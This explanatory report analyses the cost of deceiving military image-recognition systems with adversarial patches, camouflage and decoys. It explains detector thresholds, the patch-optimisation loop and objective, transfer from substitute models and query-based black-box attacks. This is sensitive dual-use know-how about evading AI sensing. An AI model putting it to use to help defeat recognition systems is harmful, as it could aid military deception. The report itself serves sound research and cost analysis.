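# What it costs to fool military image and sensor recognition with patches, camouflage and decoys

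## How military recognition systems work and what an attacker must pay for

Military image recognition uses machine-learning models to find vehicles, aircraft, weapons and people in pictures from cameras, thermal imagers and radar. Armed forces turned to it because they collect far more imagery than their analysts can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the pictures its satellites take in a single day. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports the estimate in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

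Soldiers hid from aerial observers and built dummy tanks to mislead them long before recognition was automated. Now a mathematical model interprets the sensor data before a person sees the result, and it makes different mistakes from a human eye. An opponent who wants to exploit those mistakes without breaking into a computer network has to change what the sensor records. That takes money, labour and sometimes knowledge of the model, and whether the attack is worth using depends on how much of each it requires.

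### From sensor to decision

A drone films a truck on a country road. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and the number of pixels that cover the truck depends on the camera and the distance. Engineers express this as ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. An 8-metre truck is 80 pixels long at 10 centimetres per pixel and 16 pixels long at 50 centimetres. A thermal camera would record the heat of the engine instead. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night, would record bright returns from the truck's metal surfaces and right angles. An object's signature is how it appears to one kind of sensor, so the truck has a different signature for each.

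Every frame then goes to an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors typically produce many candidate boxes, most of them useless, so whoever sets up the system picks a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it.

Suppose a detector reports only objects that score at least 0.50 (the numbers here are invented). On a clear frame it gives a truck 0.83 and a roadside shed 0.34, so it reports only the truck. The crew then covers part of the truck, and its score drops to 0.46. The detector still produces a box around the truck but discards it, so the output for that frame is empty. The attacker only had to get the score below 0.50, not down to zero. The defender could recover the truck by lowering the threshold to 0.30, but the detector would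 then report the shed as well.

A score of 0.83 often doesn't mean an 83 percent chance of being right. A US Air Force targeting algorithm was right 25 percent of the time while its output implied 90 percent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. A sensible threshold has to be based on error counts from realistic images.

Recall is the share of real targets that the system reports. If 100 trucks drive past and it reports 70 of them, recall is 70 percent. Precision is the share of reports that are real. If the system also reports 20 sheds as trucks, precision is 70 out of 90, or 78 percent. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study on testing AI for the US Air Force, notes that a system that fixes targets for a weapon may need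 high precision at the expense of recall, while a surveillance system may need the reverse. A truck is easier to hide from a system with the weapon's setting, because that setting misses more real targets.

With video, the next stage is a tracker, which links boxes from one frame to the next into a single moving object and can carry that object across short gaps, so vanishing from one frame achieves little. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research institute RAND, calculated that even a pattern with a 99 percent success rate would leave a moving vehicle correctly identified about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to build a track. This matches one frame in a hundred at 30 frames per second, but it is an average. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the correct identifications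 probably come in clumps, and a long gap between clumps would disrupt a track more than evenly spaced short ones.

A person usually makes the final check. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues analysed, software combines the detections from several sensors, and people then review its reports because they have time for only a small part of the raw feeds. Reviewers can therefore reject a shed that the detector mistook for a truck, but they may never see a truck that scored below the detection threshold.

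Some drones do the recognition on board, so the operator's role may end before the target is identified. A speaker in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian news report, said that an operator guides the drone to the target's area and that, if the link then drops, the drone can search for the target and identify it alone. He still expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term, partly because a drone that goes wrong on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

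### The two errors an attacker can buy

A missed detection (a false negative) occurs when the system fails to report a real target. Concealment, whether with a computed pattern or an ordinary net, aims to cause missed detections, each of which protects one vehicle. A false detection (a false positive) is a report of a target that is not there. Decoys aim to cause false detections, which use up the defender's resources. Zhang and colleagues add that enough of them could force the defender to ignore the system altogether.

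Some failures are hard to classify. In RAND's trial with a Jeep and a camera drone, one detector often labelled the Jeep a building even with no patch present. At about 100 feet, with patches on, two of the detectors reported one Jeep as two objects. If the task is to find vehicles, the building label counts as a missed detection because the detector reports no vehicle. The double report is harder to score because the Jeep was detected, but the bounding box and the count are wrong. Success rates for the same pattern can differ a good deal depending on how testers score such cases.

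Lowering the confidence threshold helps a defender find hidden trucks but also lets in less convincing fakes, while raising it keeps out more fakes but makes hiding easier. For a given model, changing the threshold cannot make both hiding and faking harder. An opponent who covers real vehicles with nets and puts up dummies at the same time benefits from this trade-off.

### Computed patterns, conventional camouflage and decoys

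An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a model err, and it covers part of an object or its surroundings. Adversarial camouflage covers a whole vehicle or garment. To hide a vehicle, the designer calculates which colour changes would lower a detector's score for it, applies them and repeats. In a white-box attack, the designer has the target model, including its weights. A black-box attack is one in which the designer doesn't know the model's weights, architecture or training data. The designer then computes the pattern on a substitute model and relies on it also fooling the target, which is called transfer. Most designs for hiding vehicles aim at missed detections, but the same mathematics can produce a chosen wrong answer. In one demonstration, a classifier identified a 3D-printed turtle with a special texture as a rifle.

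Conventional camouflage means paint, nets, foliage and covers that nobody optimised against a particular model. It lowers contrast, breaks up an outline or blocks the view, and it can work on people as well as on software. The stripes on some Russian trucks count as conventional camouflage if no one optimised them against a detector. Zhang and colleagues concluded that non-adversarial techniques are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than computed attacks, but their direct comparison was in audio. Slightly slowing a recording's sampling rate cut a speaker-identification model's accuracy from 82 to 32 percent, while a sophisticated computed attack cut it only to 70 percent. Their drone trial compared a patched Jeep with a bare one and did not test a netted one.

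A decoy is a fake target, such as an inflatable or wooden vehicle, meant to pass for a real one. Its builder doesn't need access to the model, but does need a fair idea of which sensors will be used, because the decoy has to reproduce the signature each one records. A plywood launcher that looks real in daylight video still lacks the warm engine a thermal camera would detect. RAND's study left decoys for future work, so its sceptical conclusions about computed patterns do not cover decoys.

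### What the attacker pays for

The price of a patch on a vehicle covers six items, and printing is only one of them.

| Component | What it covers | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Specialists' time, images of the vehicle and terrain, computing | Once per design |
| Access to the model | Obtaining the model, its training data or details of its architecture; failing that, building a substitute | Once per target model |
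| Materials | Vinyl, paint, netting, timber, inflatable hulls, heat sources | Per vehicle or decoy |
| Installation labour | Hours of fitting, painting or erecting, and the time a vehicle is out of service | Per vehicle or decoy |
| Upkeep | Cleaning, repair, repainting, moving a decoy, fuel or power | Per vehicle or decoy, for as long as it is in use |
| Replacement | A new design where needed, and a new round of materials and fitting | Each time the old one stops working |

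Access varies more in cost than anything else an attacker must pay for. The National Academies judged that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. In the same chapter, they acknowledge that an attack built on a more accessible model may also work against the target. The attacker then pays for a substitute model instead of espionage and accepts a lower chance of success. Breaking into the computers is a separate expense. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for someone who already has network access, a cyber attack on the AI is often more practical than a mathematical one.

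Costs that fall once and costs that fall on every vehicle behave very differently as a fleet grows. Write F for design plus access, v for materials, fitting and upkeep on one vehicle, and N for the number of vehicles. One generation of a pattern then costs

F + N × v, or F/N + v per vehicle.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that expertise has a fixed cost (F) of $60,000 and that vinyl and labor cost $400 per vehicle (v). The total is then $6,400 per vehicle for a platoon equipping ten vehicles and $460 per vehicle for an army equipping a thousand. Expertise accounts for $6,000 of the platoon's cost per vehicle but only $60 of the army's. Most of the army's cost is vinyl and labor, which a better algorithm would not reduce.

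The attacker pays these costs again each time a pattern has to be replaced. Pattern lifetime is how long a pattern works before the defender retrains or replaces the target model. If the thousand-vehicle army needs four generations of its pattern in a year, at the same price each time, it pays about $1,840 per vehicle instead of $460. With a net, the attacker has little or no F to pay again, and no single software update makes the net worthless, although a model trained on enough pictures of netted trucks may get better at finding them.

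That lifetime may depend mostly on how long the defender takes to notice the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and deploying a software update takes hours, but they call the time to detection highly variable because it depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. Material for retraining can accumulate quickly. Ukraine's drones generate over 50,000 video streams a month, and the dataset built from them gets daily updates, according to the country's Ministry of Defence in *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*. Ukrainian defence companies also favour small onboard models that they can retrain quickly, as CSIS describes in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

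The attacker has to redesign the pattern only when the defender deploys a new model, which doesn't necessarily happen every day even if new data arrives daily. But the attacker may not know when the model has changed. The crew of a patched truck can't see the recognition system's confidence score, so it either buys replacements on a guess or keeps driving with a pattern that may no longer work.

### Recognition in the field, as of 2026

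The best-documented American system is Maven Smart System, a Pentagon software platform that gathers intelligence feeds on one map. Its computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with yellow boxes. Analysts validate the labels, and a user can then choose a weapon and order the strike from the same screen. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war in Iran.

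That number doesn't measure how well the detectors work, because a target on Maven's map may have come from an intercepted signal or an old file. One command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, a US think tank on technology and security, finds that American intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on workflows built around human analysts to exploit imagery. Public judgements of Maven's quality tend to be impressions. AFCEA, a defence-communications association, reported that the deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, an early user, gave it a "C" in 2024. CSIS considers it much improved since the corps' 2023–2024 exercises.

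Avengers, a computer-vision platform inside Ukraine's DELTA battlefield system, identifies 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to detect a single unit, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*. Taken literally, the 70 percent is recall, but Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports the defence minister's figure as "accuracy" in detecting unique pieces of equipment, which could mean several things. The ministry's announcement gives no test conditions or false-detection rate. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, adds that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light. This claim matters for estimating the cost of an effective camouflage net, but the site cites no test. In October 2025 the ministry was still working to launch night-time detection.

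Recognition systems can also run on the weapon itself. According to experts cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets on their own after being launched towards a designated area, and were trained using thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. The report gives no recall figure for the drones.

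Much of the missing information is secret. RNZ (2024) reported that Ukraine's ministry declined to tell journalists anything about Avengers beyond an earlier statement that it spots 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Recall can't be calculated from that count without knowing how many vehicles were actually there. An outsider estimating the cost of a deception would also want the thresholds, the recall at each distance and in each kind of weather, and the dates of model updates, all of which armed forces have good reason to keep secret.

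Some of this may be unknown inside the military as well. On its page for *SABER*, a Pentagon research programme that is building a team to attack the military's own AI, DARPA states that researchers typically test such attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. It describes the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as "largely unknown".

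## How an adversarial patch is computed

A detector's score for a truck depends on the picture's pixels and on the detector's weights, the millions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the detector recognises trucks. The designer of a patch uses the same mathematics but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a small group of pixels until the detector stops recognising the truck. The designer prints the patch only after it works on screen.

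### The optimisation loop

The designer first needs a model to run, normally a stand-in for the opposing army's. The designer can build a detector for overhead pictures without secret material. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues started from YOLOv3, a public model, and trained it further on 20,306 overhead pictures of cars.

The attacker next needs pictures of the objects to hide. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch about 40 centimetres square that hides the person holding it from a detector. They ran the detector over ordinary photographs and used the boxes it drew around people, so nobody had to mark them by hand.

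The pattern starts as random colours. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It pastes the current pattern onto the target objects in a small batch of pictures, varying the size, angle and brightness.
2. It runs the detector on the altered pictures and records the highest score in each.
3. It works backwards through the detector to calculate, for every pixel of the pattern, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced that score, and by how much.
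4. It shifts all the pixels a little in the helpful direction and takes the next batch.

Step 3 makes the search feasible because a single backward pass computes which way to adjust every value in the pattern. A pattern of 256 by 256 pixels in three colour channels has 196,608 adjustable values, far too many to test one at a time.

How well the patch works depends heavily on the score chosen in step 2. YOLOv2, the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, gives each box an objectness score (how likely it is to contain any object) and a score for each class. When they lowered only the "person" score, the detector still found 78 percent of the people it had found without a patch. Lowering objectness cut that to 26 percent, while a patch of random noise left it at 87 percent. Attacking the class score also tended to make the detector label the person as something else, and one of their patches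 that targeted both scores came to resemble a teddy bear.

Some detectors, such as the newer YOLOv10, have no objectness score. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* and had to lower its confidence in the "person" class instead.

### The objective

The loop needs a single number to reduce. For a pattern P, that number is usually of the form

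L(P) = E[ S(x, t(P)) ] + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P)

Here x is a picture, t is a random change in how the pattern appears in it, and S is the detector's highest score with the pattern in place. E is the average over pictures and changes. The other two terms penalize patterns that would print or photograph badly, and the designer chooses their weights, α and β.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging, which is called Expectation over Transformation. Earlier computed patterns often failed when the camera moved. Athalye and colleagues drew new random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise at every step, so that the pattern had to work across all of them. The classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger, more visible change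 to the object's appearance.

An attacker wants the detection score to fall below the threshold in as many frames as possible, and the pattern with the lowest average score may not achieve this. Suppose (with invented numbers) that pattern A lowers a truck's score to 0.10 in three frames but leaves it at 0.85 in a fourth, while pattern B lowers it to 0.40 in all four. A has the lower average, 0.29 against 0.40, but at a threshold of 0.50 B hides the truck in all four frames and A in only three. One remedy is to stop rewarding reductions below a chosen level. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) does this so that the optimiser doesn't keep working on parts of a vehicle that the model already misses.

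NPS is the non-printability score. For each pixel p, the software finds the closest colour c in a list C of colours that a printer can produce, and then adds up the distances:

NPS(P) = Σ min |p − c|, with the minimum taken over all c in C

A pattern scores zero if all its colours are on the list of printable colours. The list is often generic rather than measured from the printer the attacker will use.

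TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σ √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

A plain sheet scores zero and television static scores very high. Without this term, the optimiser tends to produce something close to static, most of which a distant camera would blur into grey.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, still use this three-part objective, with a weight of 0.01 on printability and 2.5 on total variation. The weights don't show which term matters more, because the terms have different scales. Woo and Lee took both values from earlier work and found in preliminary experiments that 2.5 gave a reasonable compromise between a natural look and a strong attack. They also found that adding simulated weather to the training pictures did not necessarily improve the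 patches.

Making a pattern printable can remove most of its effect. In one comparison by Shrestha and colleagues, a patch 1.2 metres across succeeded 4.2 percent of the time when the optimiser could set every pixel freely, but 0.1 percent of the time with limits on fine detail, colour and overall design.

### An early military case: aircraft seen from above

den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, applied the method to large military assets, which are hard to cover with a net. Most of the team worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and some at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. There was a naval precedent from 2019, in which Aurdal and colleagues designed patches that made an image classifier label a military vessel as civilian. That attack changed the label on a ship, whereas den Hollander and colleagues wanted the detector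 to report no aircraft at all.

One study cut aerial and satellite pictures from a public collection into tiles, and used 2,200 tiles containing aeroplanes for design and 850 for testing. The target was a copy of YOLOv2 already trained on the same collection. Since an aeroplane seen from above can point in any direction, the researchers rotated the patch through 360 degrees during design, and the finished patterns consist mostly of rings.

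For comparison, the team also pasted on patches of random noise of the same size. This size-matched control separates the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the aircraft. The results are given in average precision, which combines precision and recall at every threshold into one number. The score without any patch is 100 by construction, because they treated the detector's own output on the unaltered pictures as the truth.

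| Patch | Width and height, as a share of the aircraft's box | Average precision with noise | Average precision with computed pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% × 20% | 52.6 | 5.6 | 47.0 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% × 10% | 94.0 | 37.8 | 56.2 |
| Two smaller ones, on the aircraft | 7.5% × 7.5% each | 95.4 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| Small and less colourful, on the aircraft | 10% × 10% | 94.3 | 77.4 | 16.9 |
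| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% × 20% | 99.0 | 83.3 | 15.7 |

The large patch hid the most aircraft. With the threshold set so that four in five reports were correct, the detector found none of the aircraft carrying it. But the noise patch, which costs nothing to design, produced nearly half of the drop in detection. On an aircraft that fills a box 30 metres square, the large patch would measure 6 by 6 metres and the small one 3 by 3. The small patch therefore needs a quarter of the material, and it benefits more from the computed pattern.

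A patch on the ground barely worked, though it would have spared the crew from attaching anything to the aircraft. Muting the patch's colours to make it less obvious to people removed most of its effect on the software.

A finished design can also lose much of its effect when resized. When den Hollander and colleagues shrank the large pattern to the small size, it beat noise by only 23.6 points, compared with 56.2 for the pattern designed at that size. An army with several sizes of aircraft or vehicle might therefore have to pay for several designs.

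The paper's evidence is too limited to support its conclusion that patches look more practical than camouflage nets. The team pasted every patch digitally, tested it on the same model they had designed it against, and never tested a net. They describe the noise patch as similar to a net, but even the large noise patch covers only 4 percent of the aircraft's bounding box, while a net can cover the whole aircraft.

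### One pattern for every vehicle

Den Hollander and colleagues used one pattern for all types of aeroplane. An army would also want a single pattern for its trucks, because it cannot know which frame the enemy's drone will capture. A universal pattern has to work on different vehicles, from different heights and in different light, but a change that lowers the score in one frame can raise it in another.

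This handicap is mathematical. If Lᵢ(P) is the loss of pattern P on frame i, then for any n frames

min over P of (1/n) Σ Lᵢ(P) ≥ (1/n) Σ min over P of Lᵢ(P)

The left side is the best result one shared pattern can achieve, and the right side is the average result when each frame has its own best pattern. They are equal only if a single pattern is best for every frame. The formula doesn't give the size of the gap, which has to be measured.

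Shrestha and colleagues did so on 24 simulated views of two pickup trucks from almost directly overhead. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as vehicle or background instead of drawing boxes. An attack counted as successful if the model no longer located a truck it had located without the patch. All the patches were 2 metres across.

The printable universal patch succeeded on 10 of the 24 views, and a universal patch that could use any colours succeeded on 14. Patches fitted to a single view succeeded on all 24, even when limited to printable colours. The printable single-view patches also erased 26 percent of the truck's pixels outside the area they covered, compared with 3 percent for the printable universal patch.

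The 100 percent figure is an upper limit on real-world performance, because Shrestha and colleagues tested each single-view patch on the same frame they had fitted it to and left out the random variations in viewing and printing that the printable universal patch had to withstand. They did show that the universal patches' weaker results were not merely a failure to generalise to new trucks. A universal patch with unrestricted colours erased only 3.3 percent of the vehicle pixels outside its own area even on the vehicles it was designed for.

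The 24 views were also favourable ones. Across all the heights and angles in the test set, the printable universal patch succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for a plain grey square of the same size and 0.1 percent for an ordinary printed decal. The apparent value of the computed pattern therefore depends heavily on the choice of control. Against four object detectors, none of the patches in the main comparison beat the decal by more than 2.6 percentage points.

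A patch can also be designed for one place, which is a middle course between designing for a single frame and designing for every frame. Du and colleagues photographed a particular street and a particular car park and computed patches for each. This approach could suit aircraft that always park on the same apron, but it would help much less with a truck that drives through both forest and town in a day.

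### What design consumes

Papers report images and optimisation steps fairly often, processor time sometimes, and labour hardly at all.

| Work | Images for design | Length of one run | Processor time per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | Public set of pedestrian photographs | Not reported | Not reported |
| den Hollander and colleagues | 2,200 | 200 passes through the images | About 30 hours on a GTX 1080 Ti |
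| Shrestha and colleagues | 855 views of vehicles | 3,000 steps, one view each | Not reported |

The GTX 1080 Ti is a consumer graphics card. Bayer and colleagues computed each of their patches against YOLOv10 by making 150 passes through a public set of pedestrian photographs.

An army that wants to hide its own vehicles can collect images of them cheaply by flying a drone overhead. Du and colleagues needed 780 pictures for the street, taken from the tenth floor of a building, and 500 for the car park, taken by a drone at 60 metres. They also checked the detector's boxes by hand and removed the false ones.

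Much of the software is free. Thys et al., Du et al. and Bayer et al. all published their code, and den Hollander et al. built on the method of Thys et al. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a public software library that includes a component for averaging over random transformations. The component works on classifiers, so a designer has to adapt it to attack a detector.

One run is seldom enough, because the result depends partly on the random starting point. Shrestha and colleagues did three runs with identical settings and got patches that succeeded between 12.7 and 17.2 percent of the time on the same model. Running the program three times and keeping the best patch takes more processor time but hardly any more work.

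Skilled labour is harder to avoid when a run fails. In one run by Shrestha and colleagues, the loss rose by 8 percent over 3,000 steps, and the resulting patch succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for an ordinary decal. The team rewrote the attack term and the way the program chose colours, and the next patch succeeded 5.9 percent of the time. A less experienced team might have decided after the first result that this kind of model was immune. Shrestha and colleagues also found four faults in the software for their physical tests, each of which had produced a plausible but wrong number instead of an error message.

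They don't report how many hours such work took, and neither do Thys and colleagues or den Hollander and colleagues. At an assumed rental rate of $1 an hour for a graphics card, the processor time for the five aircraft patches would cost about $150. Two weeks of one engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $8,000, more than fifty times as much.

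## What knowledge of the target model is worth

Den Hollander and colleagues tested their aircraft patches on the same detector they had used to compute them. An army that wants to hide trucks from an enemy drone usually has to compute its pattern on a substitute detector and rely on it also working against the real one. The army can also spend money to learn more about the real detector, but this makes sense only if the pattern then works much better.

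### What an opponent could know

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the weights. An image detector learns its features from the pixels, so besides the data and weights, the attacker's knowledge is mainly of the architecture, meaning the layout of the network. Query access is different because it lets an attacker submit images to the model and see its outputs without seeing inside it.

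| Knowledge | How an opponent might come by it | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The defender uses a published model unchanged; a leak; a captured device that runs the model on board | None for a published model, otherwise espionage or technical analysis, repeated after each update |
| Training data | Public or commercial image collections; a leak; the opponent's own pictures of similar scenes | Licences, flights, and people to label the pictures |
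| Architecture | Technical papers, company marketing, the hardware in a captured device | Analysts' time |
| Query access | Buying the same commercial product; a captured device that still works; watching which vehicles the enemy finds | Purchase and testing, or lost vehicles |
| Nothing | | Building a substitute on guesswork and accepting more failures |

An attacker who has the model's weights normally also knows its architecture and can run unlimited queries on their own copy. Knowledge of the weights also goes out of date fastest, because a defender who retrains a detector every month changes its weights each time but may keep the same architecture for years.

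Much of the rest may already be public. Labelled data is expensive, so most organisations use public or commercial datasets, and many developers start from pretrained models in public repositories, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. A military developer who trains a public model further can keep the final weights secret, but an opponent can still download the original model.

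Query access can be enough to compute a patch, at least in the laboratory. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes software that builds patches from a detector's outputs alone. The patches strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially affected YOLOS, which uses the newer transformer design.

Watching the battlefield provides far poorer information. Each trip by a patterned vehicle shows only whether it survived, and it may have survived only because no drone was looking. Suppose one pattern hides a truck on 50 percent of trips and another on 60 percent. The army would need about 390 trips with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists. If the rates were 20 and 60 percent, about 20 trips each would be enough. Observation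 can therefore identify a useless pattern, but improving a decent one this way takes far more trips.

### RAND's five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each kind of knowledge adds. They trained a small convolutional neural network, a common type of image model, on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour pictures. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog, a car or a ship. The network labelled 73 percent of clean pictures correctly.

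They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel of a picture x up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the model's error L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker has to calculate the gradient ∇ₓL on some model. In the white-box case, that model was the target. In the other four cases, it was a substitute that the researchers trained using only what the attacker was supposed to know. When the attacker didn't know the architecture, the researchers assumed the attacker would guess it wrong. They made 10,000 attack pictures from images the target had not been trained on.

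| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data and architecture (white box) | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these (black box) | 55 | 18% |

The black-box attacker, who had no knowledge of the target model, achieved 85 percent of the fully informed attacker's effect. The black-box attack left the network with 18 percent accuracy, only 8 points above the 10 percent expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes.

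Compared with knowing nothing about the target, knowing the architecture added 3 points, knowing the data added 2, and knowing both added 8. Knowing the weights as well added only 2 more. Architecture and data plausibly help more in combination because a substitute needs both to resemble the target closely. But the gaps are small, and Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for each case, so retraining the same networks from a different random start might change the order of the middle rows.

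They also repeated the black-box attack after heavily blurring the substitute's training pictures, to imitate an attacker with a different camera. The target's accuracy under attack was 20 percent, compared with 18 percent without the blurring.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to a drone's detector. When the attacker had only the data, the guess about architecture was only slightly wrong, because the substitute was the same type of network with 32 hidden layers instead of 64. (A note describes the target as having three layers, so those numbers may refer to something else, such as the width of a layer.) Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the substitute may have come out very similar to the target because CIFAR-10 is so uniform.

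The attack was also unrealistic because the attacker could digitally alter every pixel and calculate new changes for each picture. A real truck carries the same pattern in every frame and can't change the road around it. The experiment also didn't test random changes of the same size, so some of the 55 points may reflect the network's general fragility rather than the attack's design. Zhang and colleagues call the set-up simplistic and recommend that the Pentagon run similar tests on its production models.

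Later work has examined mismatches between attacker and defender more systematically. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and Marchiori, 2023) varied the data source, model architecture and class balance across three computer-vision tasks, and found that mismatches reduced the attacks' effect by a non-negligible amount. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) simplifies this scheme to four combinations of same or different data and architecture, and notes that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution.

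### Transfer between realistic detectors

Practical object detectors differ more than RAND's networks did. YOLO models predict all their boxes in one pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them, and D-DETR is built on a transformer. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on pedestrian detectors in fixed cameras, tested patches across these families.

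| Patch computed on | Tested on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74–75% |

Knowing the target model's family could gain this attacker more than 50 percentage points, far more than anything in RAND's table.

Other studies found that patches designed against one family of detectors work quite well against others. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports successful transfer from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN and in the other direction. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) found that patches designed on older detectors were still effective on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETR2. Both teams set out to make patches that transfer, so their results are closer to what a skilled designer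 can achieve than to what an average patch does.

The evidence for vehicles is similar. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports that patches transferred among three YOLO versions and an R-CNN detector on visible and infrared drone imagery. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), whole-vehicle camouflage computed on Faster R-CNN or ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, reduced average precision on unseen models by at least 47.1 percent. Whole-vehicle camouflage gives a designer much more surface to alter than a patch does, but it costs more to apply.

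*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compares its computed patterns with reference patterns, much as den Hollander and colleagues used noise for comparison. Across several YOLO architectures, the computed patterns lowered average precision by about 0.37 more than the reference patterns did. That is a substantial effect, though all the target models belonged to the YOLO family.

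Copying a pattern from a published paper is the cheapest black-box attack, but it seems to work poorly. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, Quaranta (2025) pasted ten patches from three earlier papers, including the aircraft patches and those of Thys and colleagues, onto pictures of small drones. He tested them on versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 that he had fine-tuned to detect drones, some with synthetic training pictures and some without.

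The most effective patch lowered recall from 91 to 88 percent for a YOLOv10 model trained only on real pictures, and from 94 to 84 percent for one trained on real and synthetic pictures. The largest drop was for a YOLOv5 model, from 96 to 79 percent. Another of the leading patches didn't change the recall of the YOLOv10 model trained only on real pictures. The source table's headings for precision, recall and F1, a score that combines the two, appear to be in the wrong order, so these figures assume the order that makes the three scores consistent.

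These patches had been designed for other models and other kinds of target (aeroplanes seen from above, people, or image classifiers). Quaranta then computed new patterns directly against his detectors, and these reduced detection by all three YOLO versions.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found a similarly small effect with patches that were not optimised for detectors, which lowered mean average precision by 3.0 to 4.4 points on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 to YOLOv11. The drop was much larger when natural image noise was added, with YOLOv8 falling from 36.7 to 15.9. However, the comparison has no figure for noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop.

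Commercial products are a stricter test because the experimenters don't know what model is inside. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks on four vehicle models whose systems represented at least 33.2 percent of those sold in the United States in 2023. Of 30 combinations of sign, vehicle, attack method and substitute model, 28 had no effect. One attack method had fooled a commercial vehicle in its original paper but failed on all four vehicles here. Even so, some commercial systems were much more vulnerable than academic models.

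*FlyTrap* (2025) describes patterns that lure a camera drone closer to the person it is following. The most transferable pattern succeeded 18.2 percent of the time against models it wasn't designed for, and tests on three consumer drones suggested that the attack could also affect commercial products.

An attacker who owns the product can test several designs and keep whichever works. If only two in 30 combinations succeed, being able to test may help more than a better algorithm.

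### When a substitute is good enough

A little geometry helps to explain these mixed results. Let g be the gradient of the target model's error, which points in the direction of pixel changes that hurt it most, and let θ be the angle between g and the same gradient on the substitute. If the attacker makes a small change of size ε in the substitute's direction, the target's error rises by approximately

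ε · |g| · cos θ

An attacker who has the target's weights gets the full effect, because θ is zero, while one who uses a substitute model gets only the fraction cos θ of it. The other factor, |g|, is the target's general sensitivity to changes and doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. The formula is only a rough guide here because it applies to small changes and a patch is a large one.

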